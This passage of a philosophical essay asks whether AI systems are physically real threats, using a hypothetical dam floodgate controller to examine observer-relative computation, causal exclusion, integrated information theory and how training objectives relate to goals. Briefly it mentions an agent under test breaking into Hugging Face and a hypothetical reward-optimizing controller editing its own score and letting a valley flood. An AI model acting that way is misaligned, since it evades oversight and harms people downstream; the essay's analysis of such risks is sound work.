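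Piccinini's account allows for mistakes. Suppose a memory cell picks up stray electrons, so that a threshold of 3.5 metres reads as 3.0. On a purely causal account, the controller is now correctly computing a different rule, whereas on Piccinini's it is miscomputing, as the dam's owners would say. His account also requires an explanation of where functions come from, and for a floodgate controller that explanation has to mention the people who built it or benefit from it. This is some dependence on people, but it doesn't bring back free interpretation, since nobody can give a boulder the function of opening the gate by thinking of it that way.

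In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (2023), Corey Maley criticizes the requirement that the vehicles be independent of their material. He argues that it can be read in two ways and that the account fails on both. On one reading, too many things count as computers. A device that divides a stream of water in fixed proportions starts to look like a computer that works out fractions, because a similar device could divide a stream of sand. On the other reading, natural computation such as the brain's may not count at all, since the details of the brain's chemistry may matter to what it does. This is a difficulty for a general theory of computation, especially one meant to cover brains. It makes little difference to whether the controller computes, because it does so on either reading.

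Neal Anderson and Piccinini return to mappings in their *robust mapping account* (2024), which sets three conditions. The system must have physical states for every value of every variable in the computation. Its physical changes must match the computational ones. And each physical state paired with a computational state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as its partner does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the third condition with a rock warming in the morning sun. Someone reads its first and third temperatures as 0 and its second and fourth as 1, so the rock seems to run a program that alternates between them. But anyone who knows the temperature also knows how many steps the program has taken, which they couldn't work out from "0" alone, so the mapping relies on information that isn't in the computation.

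Taken literally, the third condition is hard for real chips to meet. In a common family of 5-volt chips, any input above 2 volts counts as high. Electrical noise is more likely to push an input of 2.01 volts below that limit than one of 4.9 volts, so the exact voltage is a slightly better guide to what may happen next than the fact that the input is high. A defender can reply that the chip very nearly meets the condition, while the warming rock is far from meeting it. That seems good enough for telling computers from rocks, though it makes implementation a matter of degree.

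*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about walls, using a measure that counts only independent outputs, meaning outputs that nobody can predict from one another. A wall doesn't produce such outputs in response to different inputs, however someone relabels its molecules, so it scores about zero.

These accounts disagree about brains and about what counts as a computer, but none of them implies that a wall runs WordStar. Searle wrote in the same book that a better definition of computation, one that requires causal connections between a program's states, could rule out the wall example. He thought a deeper problem would remain, because nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1.

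### One gate with two names

After the drowning, the engineers at the dam fit a second depth sensor. Each sensor puts out 5 volts when it reads more than 3.0 metres and 0 volts otherwise. A logic gate, a small circuit that combines signals, takes both outputs and sends 5 volts towards the motor only if both are 5 volts. Bishop and Nasuto use such a gate, taken from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues, to show that computation depends on an observer.

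| First sensor | Second sensor | Output | With 5 V read as 1 | With 5 V read as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

If 5 volts means 1, the circuit computes AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are. If 5 volts means 0, the same circuit computes OR, because its output is 1 when either input is. Engineers use both conventions. A technician who reads 5 volts as "danger" will say the floodgate opens if the first *and* the second sensor report danger. One who reads 0 volts as "safe" will say it stays shut if the first *or* the second reports safe. Both are describing the same circuit, and they agree about when the floodgate will open. On the afternoon of the flood, this circuit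 would have kept the floodgate shut despite the false reading and saved the fisherman, whichever description the technician used.

Someone who labels each of the three wires separately has more freedom, with eight ways to read the gate. But under all eight, three of the four input combinations give one output and the fourth gives the other. No labelling turns it into a gate that ignores one of the sensors, or into one that responds when exactly one of them is high. Bishop and Nasuto themselves note that the number of consistent readings shrinks as a system becomes more complex, although some choice of labels always remains.

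On one view, computation is a relation between a machine and an interpretation, not a property of the machine. Whether a gate is called AND or OR does depend on interpretation. Ma and Kanai (2026) give the fullest reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They accept the point about labels but deny that it covers everything people mean by computation, writing that "the labelling does not make the gate switch." An engineering convention determines which voltage counts as "1", but the device determines whether that voltage turns on a transistor, which then drives another.

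To separate the two, they propose asking what stays the same when names change and what happens when somebody interferes with the machine. Calling the first sensor's wire "B" instead of "A" doesn't affect what the machine does. Cutting the wire does, and a description of the circuit can be right or wrong about the effect, while a label makes no prediction that could be wrong.

Before anyone can test a system, somebody has to decide where it ends, which quantities to track and what kinds of interference to consider. Bishop and Nasuto say that the physical facts don't settle these choices, so even a careful account of a mechanism needs an observer. Ma and Kanai grant that scientists make these choices, but point out that evidence can count against them. Someone who leaves the second sensor out of her model of the control system will predict that the gate opens whenever the first reads high,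 and one faulty reading will prove her wrong. Ma and Kanai also admit that they have no principle by which a system determines its own boundary. This is a gap in a theory of consciousness, which should determine whether a system is conscious without anyone first choosing its boundary. But every science of complicated objects has the same gap, and hearts would still pump blood if physiologists had never chosen to study them.

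### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

In March 2026 Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, turned observer-relativity into an argument that no program could ever be conscious. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepMind Scientist's Paper Claims AI Can Simulate Consciousness*, people downloaded his paper tens of thousands of times within months, and widely shared posts presented it as a finding by Google. It carries a disclaimer that its conclusions are not his employer's. As Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, sets it out, the argument runs roughly like this:

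1. A machine computes only if something maps its physical states, such as voltages, to abstract states, such as numbers or the idea of red.
2. Abstract states are concepts, and a concept exists only in a being that has formed it out of its own experience.
3. Physics does not supply the mapping. A circuit can settle into stable voltages, but treating a range of voltages as one symbol from a fixed set is the work of an experiencing agent, whom he calls the *mapmaker*.
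4. So consciousness has to exist before computation can, and computation cannot be what produces it.
5. What a symbol stands for does no causal work. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch in the same way if the symbol meant nothing.
6. A program can therefore *simulate* experience, by tracking how concepts relate to one another, but it cannot *instantiate* experience, which would take the physical processes that make experience up.

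He does not claim that only living things can be conscious. He writes that if an artificial system were ever conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution and not its program.

Lerchner illustrates the third premise mainly with a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series could be read as a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of stock prices, depending on the key someone applies. He uses this example against Piccinini, whose account, he thinks, hides the mapmaker without removing it. He answers other objections in the same way. To the objection that neural networks work with continuous quantities, he replies that their chips store these as floating-point numbers, which are symbols from a finite set. An analogue chip would escape that description, but he argues that a mapmaker would still have to identify some state of the chip as its readout.

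The melody shows that a single series of voltages has no fixed meaning, but not that a machine has no fixed organisation. Ma and Kanai reply that a machine is a structured set of possible series, and that interfering with it reveals which set it is. Lerchner's other example supports his critics more than it supports him. He points out that a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event but changes nothing in the computation, because the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. But both voltages also have the same effect on the next transistor, and would even if nobody who understood the chip were alive. The circuit therefore determines which voltages belong together, although people chose the names of the two symbols.

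Lerchner also uses the word "computation" in two senses. When he discusses Piccinini, it means the sequence of abstract states, which does need a mind if abstract states are concepts. In the diagram of his own view, it means the sequence of physical tokens. Those tokens may need a mapmaker to give them a meaning, but not to affect one another. Someone who thinks that consciousness arises from the causal organisation of a brain or a machine can therefore accept everything he says about meanings and still hold that it arises from the physical sequence. Lerchner would answer that the organisation of a process is only a map of it, and that a being made of different stuff would lack whatever the map leaves out. He may be right, but this answer assumes something close to the conclusion he set out to prove.

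The second premise has attracted criticism too. *Computation Enables Action*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Alex Bogdan's complaint that Lerchner treats having a concept as if it already required consciousness, which "risks deciding the issue by definition". IBTimes UK describes another rebuttal that objects to his theory of meaning. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026), however, accepts his argument in full and adds conditions that a mapmaker must meet. Bishop and Nasuto also defend the argument and trace its main ideas to Searle and others. Their best point is that "the same computation on different hardware" always names something abstract, since the hardware differs. But being abstract doesn't make it a product of interpretation. "The same shape in different metals" is abstract too, yet a square peg won't fit a round hole of the same width, however people describe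 them.

Given these objections, Lerchner has not proved that machine consciousness is impossible. The objections don't show that any program is conscious, and Ma and Kanai say they have not settled whether a digital machine could have the right organisation.

The paper makes much smaller claims about risk than about consciousness. Lerchner wants AI safety to stop worrying about the welfare of machines and "focus entirely on the concrete risks of anthropomorphism", meaning the mistake of treating a program as a person. He calls artificial general intelligence a powerful tool, but never argues that powerful tools are harmless. He also describes how a robot's actuators turn digital outputs back into physical forces. If anything, his list of risks is too short, since the floodgate controller drowned a man even though nobody mistook it for a person. A sceptic who cites the paper to show that AI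 can't threaten anyone must also assume that only conscious things are dangerous, which Lerchner doesn't argue.

### What a simulation has

Lerchner's distinction between simulating a process and instantiating it comes from Searle, who remarked in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched. Lerchner's example is a graphics chip that models photosynthesis perfectly but makes no glucose. Such examples can reassure people who find AI risk far-fetched, because a simulated danger sounds harmless.

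Whether the comfort is justified depends on which property is being simulated. Wetness and weight do not carry over into a simulation. Being wet requires a liquid, and a simulated ten-tonne boulder adds nothing to the load on the desk under the computer.

Some simulations do what they simulate. If a program simulates a clerk alphabetizing names, the names end up in alphabetical order. A simulated calculator produces real sums, and a program that simulates a grandmaster well enough will beat people at chess. Sorting, adding and playing chess each consist in a relation between inputs and outputs, or in the order of the steps between them, and the simulation has that relation or order itself.

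Issuing a command to the floodgate is in the same category as sorting. Suppose the engineers replace the controller with a newer computer that simulates it instruction by instruction, and connect the new computer to the same sensors and motor driver. When the depth passes 3.0 metres, the simulated controller puts 3 volts on the wire and the gate rises.

What a program can physically affect depends on what it is connected to. Before the trained program ran at the dam, it had opened a simulated gate thousands of times without moving any water. The engineers then connected the same program to the real motor. "It's only a simulation" is therefore reassuring only if it means that the program isn't connected to real equipment, not if it describes the program itself. That reassurance no longer holds if the wiring changes, or if a program under test finds a connection that the testers overlooked.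 The agent that broke into Hugging Face was taking part in a test, and the commands it sent there were ordinary ones.

*Computation Enables Action* makes a similar point with a robot, in which an electrical signal closes a gripper just as a nerve signal moves a hand. Lerchner allows that voltages change things in the world, but says that the *meaning* of the symbols does not. The essay reads him as saying that computation can't change anything in the world, and presents the robot as a refutation. The example doesn't refute his argument about experience, but it is a good answer to anyone who uses that argument to show that programs can't act on the world.

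Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program connected to a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, with each square of the board controlling one lamp. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from what people use it for. They are right that its outputs are chess moves only because people play chess, but the lamps light up in a definite order whatever the visitors are thinking about.

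Which group consciousness belongs to is an open question. A digital simulation of a brain won't be conscious if consciousness depends on particular chemistry, as making glucose does, but it might be if consciousness depends on organisation at a coarser level. Ma and Kanai argue that the photosynthesis example doesn't show which is true, because everyone already agreed that glucose requires chemistry. We can know whether the simulated controller will open the gate without answering this question.

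### What an observer adds to a threat

Suppose the strongest claim about observers is true, and there is no physical fact about which program the controller is running. Some claims about the dam would then depend on our interpretation, such as whether the gate computes AND or OR, whether 3.0 "means" three metres, and perhaps whether the controller ever makes a mistake. If aims require meanings, whether the machine has a harmful aim would depend on interpretation too. The sceptic would then have a strong case against the third sense of "physically real threat", in which the system itself is the source of the aim. Searle later used observer-relativity in this way against fears of superintelligence.

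This would also be a problem for people who work on AI safety, who want to look inside a model and establish that it contains, say, a procedure for deceiving its users. If every model contains every procedure under some reading, such a finding is worthless until somebody explains why one reading is better than the others. The networks with random weights show that this is already a practical problem.

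The other two senses of threat would still apply. An engineer can trace the causes of the flood from the sensor to the water without mentioning computation, and can say which change to a memory cell would have kept the gate shut. The controller would still open the gate at a reading above 3.0 metres, for as long as it had power, even if everyone who knew what it was for had moved away years earlier.

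Money, by contrast, is observer-relative. Searle's standard example is a banknote, which is only paper unless people treat it as money. If an AI agent empties somebody's bank account, the harm exists only because people keep up the practice of banking, but the victim still can't pay the rent. Even when a harm depends on observers, it depends on what a whole society goes on doing, so the victim can't escape it by interpreting the numbers differently.

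## Whether a program causes what the machine does

A sceptic can grant that the controller is running the floodgate program and still deny that the program causes anything. The electrons in the memory cells, the voltages on the wires and the current in the motor already account for every movement of the gate, so the program might contribute nothing.

### If the electronics are enough

Philosophers developed this worry about minds. Jaegwon Kim asked how a thought can move an arm if events in the brain are already enough to move it. Thoughts, on the view he was attacking, *supervene* on brain events, which means that a person's thoughts can't change unless something physical changes too. The program's threshold supervenes on the controller's memory in the same way, because nobody can turn 3.0 into 3.5 without moving some electrons. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*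 (2026) sets out the premises of Kim's argument. Applied to the flood, it goes like this:

1. The opening of the gate was a physical event, and every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Philosophers call this the *causal closure* of the physical.
2. The sufficient cause was the electrical state of the controller, together with the sensor, the motor and the power supply.
3. The threshold supervenes on that electrical state but is not identical with it, since a different chip could hold the same threshold in a different way.
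4. If an effect has a sufficient cause, nothing that merely supervenes on that cause is also a cause of it. The exception is overdetermination, as when two bullets reach a man's heart at the same moment.
5. The gate's opening was not overdetermined like that, so the threshold did not cause it.

Step 4 is the *exclusion principle*. The same problem arises for any computer. For example, *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) asks whether a video plays because of activity in the chips or because of the video-player program.

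At most, the argument shows that the features people mention when they explain a machine by its program aren't causes. It doesn't rule out the running process, which consists of the physical events that step 2 counts as the cause. A sceptic about AI also can't use the argument to claim that humans do the harm and software doesn't, because it applies equally to brains. If the threshold can't open a gate because electrons do, then a saboteur's plan to flood the valley can't open one either, because his neurons do.

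The question is still worth answering, because accident investigators want to know whether "the threshold was too low" names a cause or only summarises one.

### What a cause has to do

Most replies use an account of causation to reject step 4. On David Lewis's account, as *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) summarises it, one event causes another, roughly, if the second would not have happened without the first. James Woodward's *interventionist* account is closer to an experiment. On this account, one factor causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second, where an intervention is a change that affects the second factor only through the first. Randomised drug trials are designed to achieve this by using a coin toss to decide who gets the drug, so that differences in the patients' earlier health can't explain why one group recovers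 more often. Woodward also gives more weight to relationships that stay stable when background conditions change.

The threshold seems to pass this test easily, since raising it to 3.5 would have kept the gate shut on the day of the flood. But Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that nobody can intervene on the threshold alone. The engineer has to change the electrons too, and they also affect the gate, so perhaps the electrons alone caused it to open. Woodward replied that an experimenter should hold fixed only those factors that could have varied independently. The electrons that make up a threshold can't stay as they are while the threshold changes, so they don't need to be held fixed. That seems right, since if they did, the temperature of a gas couldn't cause anything either, because nobody can heat a gas without changing how its molecules move.

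Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to account for it and no more. He imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at all and only red things, that pecks at a crimson square. The square's being crimson was enough to cause the peck, and its redness supervenes on its being crimson, so by the exclusion principle the redness did nothing. Yablo thought this was plainly wrong. The pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet square too, so "because it was crimson" includes a detail that didn't matter.

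List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this idea into a test with two conditions. A property F makes a difference to an effect G if, in all relevantly similar situations,

- G is present whenever F is present, and
- G is absent whenever F is absent.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. Describing the dose as "at least 150 milligrams" meets both conditions. "Above 50" fails the first, because 100 milligrams wouldn't have cured her, and "exactly 150" fails the second, because 200 would have.

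List and Menzies apply the test to research on monkeys by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded neurons in a region that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. The recordings were average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing give the same average. If a monkey's neurons had fired in a slightly different order that encoded the same intention, it would have reached for the same target. The intention therefore made the difference, rather than the exact firing pattern. List and Menzies call this *downwards exclusion*, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, the reverse of what Kim expected.

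It happens only when the higher-level relationship is *realization-insensitive*, meaning that the effect would still occur if the physical details were somewhat different. If the pigeon had been trained to peck only at crimson, the exact shade would have been the cause. Finding out which level contains the cause therefore requires examining each system.

### Two thresholds on two chips

The floodgate controller allows a direct test. Suppose the engineers have two versions of it. Chip A stores its program in flash memory, as trapped electrons. Chip B uses ferroelectric memory, which stores each digit as the direction in which a tiny crystal is polarised. In the 32-bit format, 3.0 and 2.0 differ only in the tenth digit, so on either chip the engineers can switch the threshold between them by changing one memory cell. The water stands at 2.5 metres and the sensor is working.

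| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 3.0 | gate stays shut | gate stays shut |
| Threshold 2.0 | gate opens | gate opens |

Swapping the chips doesn't change the outcome in either row, but changing the threshold changes it in both columns. So the program's threshold makes the difference, not the make of chip. As with the drug dose, the gate strictly speaking opened because the threshold was below 2.5, since a threshold of 2.2 would have opened it too.

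The exact state of chip A's memory was enough to open the gate, but the gate would also have opened if a cell had held a few electrons more or fewer, or if the engineers had fitted chip B. By the test above, that exact state was too specific to be the cause. But if the one cell on chip A that distinguishes 2.0 from 3.0 had been in its other state, the gate would have stayed shut. So both that cell and the threshold made a difference. List and Menzies prove that causes at two levels can coexist in this way. The table doesn't show that the electronics have no causal role, and the claim that only the software matters goes too far.

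The account depends on which situations count as "relevantly similar", and this looks like the easiest part to attack. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to the account and builds a replacement from Yablo's ideas, which leads him to question whether difference-making refutes the exclusion principle. The dispute is about which entries in the machine's history count as causes, and it does not change the four outcomes in the table.

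The columns don't always match. Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, did worse when he moved the same bits to another part of the chip, so both the program and the piece of silicon were difference-makers.

### Kim's rejoinder

Kim would not accept the pigeon or the table as a refutation. He took a cause to be something that *produces* its effect, and he wrote that production is "in many ways a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence". The table shows what depends on what. Kim could say that the voltages alone produced the result in each of its four boxes, and that "the threshold" is only a convenient way to sort the boxes into rows.

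List and Menzies complain that he never explains production, but refers readers to Elizabeth Anscombe, who treated it as a basic notion that needs no definition. If production means only that one event reliably guarantees another, it isn't causation. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is guaranteed not to get pregnant, but the pill isn't the cause.

Their complaint is fair but not decisive, because some philosophers have tried to say what production is. On one proposal, a cause passes energy, charge or some other conserved quantity to its effect. An engineer can follow the current from the power supply to the motor, and no additional current comes from the number 2.0. On this account of production, Kim's rejoinder succeeds against the table, which shows that the gate's behaviour depends on the threshold but gives no evidence that the threshold contributes any energy or charge of its own.

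But production is a poor guide to who or what is responsible for a flood. Suppose an engineer mistypes the threshold as 30 metres. The reservoir fills, the controller sends nothing to the motor, and water pours over the dam. No energy passed from the controller to anything, so on this account the controller didn't cause the flood, even though an inquiry would look for the mistyped number.

Kim's position also leaves software more causal power than the exclusion argument suggests. As *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* explains, he concluded that a mental state can cause physical effects, but only if it is identical to a physical state. By the same reasoning, the threshold on chip A would be identical to the state of certain memory cells and have all their causal power. Kim would deny that "having a threshold of 2.0" is a single property that causes the same effects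 on both chips. That matters to philosophers who want the special sciences to have causes of their own, but it doesn't help the man downstream.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a compromise in 1990. When water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, some particular molecule strikes the glass and breaks a bond, so that molecule produced the crack. But the temperature of the water ensured that some molecule or other would do so. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programs for* the crack, and that citing it gives a *program explanation*. They took the word from computing, where a program ensures that certain things will happen while the hardware produces them. In the same way, a threshold of 2.0 ensures that some arrangement of charges or crystals will switch on the motor. This account accepts Kim's point that the physical parts produce the effect. It also explains why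 an investigator who knew the path of every electron could know how the gate opened and still not know that it would have opened on the other chip.

In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), Douglas Hofstadter imagines a large network of dominoes that spring back up after they fall, arranged to test whether a number is prime. Given the number 641, the network tries one divisor after another, and if any of them divides 641 exactly, a certain line of dominoes will fall. An onlooker points to a domino in that line and asks why it never falls. One answer is that the domino before it never falls, and the other is that 641 is prime.

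The first answer is true of every domino that stays standing, and it only moves the question to the neighboring domino. The second explains why the whole line stays up. It also meets Yablo's demand, because the line would stay up for 643, another prime, even though different dominoes would fall elsewhere in the network. For 642 the line would fall. But a fact of arithmetic isn't holding up the domino, because nobody can intervene on whether 641 is prime. People can change the input, and whether that number is prime matters only because somebody arranged the dominoes so that its divisors affect which ones fall. If someone glued down one domino early in the network, the line might stay up for 642 too.

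### Causal power of a system's own

Integrated information theory offers a more serious reason to doubt that computers have much causal power. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed it as a theory of consciousness. It starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being unified, and infers what a physical system would need in order to have them. According to the theory, the system must have causal power over *itself*. The present state of its parts must constrain their previous and next states, and the whole must do this to a greater degree than the parts do separately. The quantity Φ (phi) measures this difference. To calculate it, a researcher finds the way of dividing the system that loses the least causal power, and measures that loss. If some division loses nothing, Φ is zero, and according to the theory the system is only a collection of parts.

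A network whose signals run only forwards, from input to output, has a Φ of zero, because its later parts never affect its earlier ones. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes two systems that Tononi and Christof Koch used to illustrate this. Both do the same job, but the small one has a Φ above zero, while the other uses more components and forward-only signals and has a Φ of zero. A brain and a digital simulation of it would be a similar pair on a much larger scale.

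*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) goes further by comparing three small networks that go through equivalent sequences of internal states as well as producing the same outputs. Each network has three units that can be on or off, giving eight possible states. An input of 1 moves the network to its next state, an input of 0 leaves it where it is, and the output is on in only one state. But the units are connected differently in each network, so according to the theory the networks have different causal structures and differ in what they are "intrinsically". *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* points out that even a unit that stays off contributes to this structure.

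Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply this to computers. They build pairs of systems from simple logical units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other and is functionally equivalent to it. They calculate that, under the theory, the two aren't equivalent in experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. They conclude that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, perhaps by simulating each neuron, without having the person's experience. On this view, experience depends on how the computer's own components are connected, and loading another program doesn't change those connections.

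Supporters of the theory also have a version of the exclusion principle. *What caused what?* (2017) allows each event at most one actual cause. When both of the dam's depth sensors read high and the gate opens, most accounts count each reading as a cause, but this one counts only the pair together. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) applies similar reasoning to free will. It argues that only a system with causal power over itself truly exists, and that only what truly exists can cause. On this view, a person is a highly integrated whole, so she, rather than her neurons, is the true cause of her actions. A conventional computer breaks up into many small, poorly integrated pieces, so no large whole would exist to cause anything, whatever program the computer ran.

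If this is correct, it supports the claim that people originate actions in a way that today's computers don't, but not the claim that computers do nothing to the world, because the argument depends on computers doing exactly what the other systems do. All three of the tiny networks switch on the same output. If that output were connected to a floodgate, the gate would open and the same flood would follow in each case. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* itself allows that computers might in principle match any function that conscious humans perform.

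Critics also have serious doubts about Φ. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) reports the common complaint that Φ is extremely difficult to calculate for complex systems. A system of only 100 units can be split in two in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, and a full calculation has to consider more than simple splits. Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano argued in 2019 that Φ isn't well defined for physical systems in general. An observer first has to choose the units and the time steps, so here too the answer depends partly on those choices. Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that a large enough array of simple logic gates, connected in the right pattern, would have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a system could be conscious, which most of his critics took as a reason to reject the theory.

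In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a problem with testing integrated information theory. Any network with feedback can be "unfolded" into one that runs only forwards and gives the same outputs over a given stretch of time. The theory says that the first may be conscious and the second can't be, but an experimenter who relies on the networks' reports can't tell them apart. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) replies that the theory should be judged on how well it explains consciousness in humans, and that more sophisticated AI systems won't settle the matter. That is a reasonable defence of a theory of consciousness, but it offers little help in deciding whether a machine is safe to connect to a dam.

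### Laws for the higher level

A proposal from 2026 tries to give the higher level causal power without denying that computers and brains obey physics. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, begin by accepting much of Kim's worry. Let x be the physical state of a system and X a higher-level property that supervenes on it. Leaving out the surroundings, their starting point is:

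x(t+1) = p(x(t)), and X(t) = b(x(t)).

Here p is the physical law and b is the rule that fixes X given x. Even if X is allowed to influence the next physical state, we can replace X with b(x), which leaves a law about x alone. X is then an *epiphenomenon*, something that accompanies the physical events without affecting them.

To avoid this they add a code, c, that tells the system which equation to satisfy. Suppose that X and Y are two small neural networks whose behaviour depends on their weights. One setting of the code might require that applying X and then Y gives the same result as applying Y and then X. The system measures how far it is from meeting this requirement, and feedback adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Another setting of the code would impose a different equation. The code changes by a law of its own, P:

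x(t+1) = p(x(t), error set by c(t)), and c(T+1) = P(c(T)).

The paper argues that the code doesn't supervene on the weights, so someone could change the code without directly touching the weights, and the weights would then change as a result. It calls this *supervenient causation*. It also argues that Kim confused the claim that physical events have only physical causes, which the paper accepts, with the claim that events at one level have causes only at that level, which it rejects.

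The mathematics works, but the result depends on what x includes. In any real machine the code has to be somewhere, such as in memory cells, or it couldn't affect the feedback. If x includes those cells, the code supervenes on x, and the paper's own substitution removes it again. The result shows that one part of a machine can vary independently of another part and set its targets. That is true and important, but it is also true of a floodgate controller with a switch for summer and winter water levels, which no physicist would find puzzling.

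A follow-up, *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback control* (2026), says Kim's argument doesn't apply to the paper's model because he never considered higher levels made up of multiple elements. But the exclusion principle applies to anything that supervenes on a sufficient physical cause, however many elements it has.

Ohmura and colleagues also reject interventionist tests of causation between levels. Nobody can alter a brain's electrical rhythms, for example, without altering the activity of its neurons, so they think people using such tests can mistake two descriptions of one thing for a cause and its effect. This is a sensible warning about claims that a whole acts on its own parts, but it doesn't apply to the two chips, because the gate is not part of the memory that holds the threshold. They admit that they don't yet know how to intervene on such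 codes in a real brain, or how a system comes to have meaningful goals. The paper gives no experimental results, so for now their proposal is a design for a kind of machine, and ordinary physical causation is enough to explain how that machine would work.

### The thermostat

The test with two thresholds and two chips would give the same result for a thermostat. In a room at 19 degrees, a setting of 21 turns the heating on and a setting of 17 leaves it off, whether the device contains a microchip or a strip of metal that bends as it warms. The difference-maker is the setting rather than the mechanism. Few people would conclude that a thermostat acts, and nobody would blame one for turning the heating on.

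Ohmura and colleagues included the second set of laws in their model to explain how an agent starts an action, because they thought ordinary cause and effect couldn't explain it. Whether or not their solution works, they were right that an agent needs more than an effect on the world. A sceptic can accept every entry in the table and still object that the threshold came from an engineer, and that the controller would have held the gate shut in the same way if she had typed a different number.

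## From an objective function to goal-directed behaviour

The engineers at the dam trained the second floodgate program to improve a score. According to step 3 of the sceptical argument, that score is the program's only goal. But the score was a formula on the training computer, and the engineers never installed it at the dam. They installed the numbers that training produced, and it isn't obvious how the program will behave once the weather or the valley changes.

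*Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that keeps moving toward the same outcome when circumstances change. A dog on its way to its bowl goes around a wall, whereas a stone rolling downhill stops at it. Training can produce programs that score well on an objective function, but experiments are needed to find out whether those programs are goal-directed in this sense and, if so, whether they pursue the outcome their trainers intended.

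### One step of training

The smallest possible example has a single weight, w. The program takes in a number x and predicts wx. Suppose that x is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1. The objective function is the squared error, and the training procedure lowers it like this:

1. The program predicts 1 × 2 = 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16.
2. The gradient measures how fast the error changes as w changes. Here it is 2x(wx − 6) = 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. The minus sign means that a larger w would give a smaller error.
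3. The procedure moves w in the opposite direction to the gradient, by a tenth of its size: 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6.
4. The program now predicts 5.2, and the squared error is 0.64.

A second step would move w to 2.92, and further steps would bring it as close to 3 as anyone likes. But if the engineers stop after one step and copy the program to another machine, they copy only the number 2.6 and the instruction to multiply by it, not the target, the squared error or the gradient.

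Nobody could work out the objective from the number, either. If the engineers had used the size of the error instead of its square, the gradient would have been −2, and a step of 0.8 would also have moved w from 1 to 2.6. If the right answer later changes from 6 to 8, the copied program will still predict 5.2, because nothing in it compares the prediction with a target.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the same point about trained systems in general. They call the objective used in training the *base objective*, and write that after training, a system's direct output "no longer depends on the base objective". The base objective explains why the weights have their particular values, but the weights determine what the trained system does.

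### What a reward does

In many tasks nobody can supply a right answer for each step. Reinforcement learning gets round this by letting the system act and giving it a numerical *reward* for the results. The system's *policy*, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. Training searches for a policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The objective is the expected discounted sum of rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29. Because later rewards still count, a penalty for flooding tomorrow can make it worth opening the dam's gate today.

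The arithmetic of training gives less support than one might expect to the idea that a system trained in this way has reward as its goal. Suppose a very crude controller has one weight, θ, and its chance of opening the gate is 1/(1 + e^−θ). When θ is 0, the chance is 50 per cent. Suppose the controller then opens the gate and the training program gives it a reward of 1. A common method, the *policy gradient*, multiplies the reward by a step size (say 1) and by the chance that the gate would have stayed shut (0.5), and adds the result to θ. This raises the chance of opening to 62 per cent. A reward of −1 would have lowered it to 38 per cent.

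The training algorithm used the reward as a multiplier when it calculated updates to θ. The controller never received the reward as an input, and all that remains of training in the controller is θ = 0.5. Training made the controller more likely to take actions that had been rewarded, which doesn't require it to represent reward, let alone want it.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, defends this conclusion in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses to get the reward without doing the task rather than do the task without the reward. A dam controller would qualify if it were offered a way to edit its own score and did so, letting the valley flood. Turner argues that we shouldn't expect training to produce such systems, though he later specified that he meant "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without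 building a model of how the world responds.

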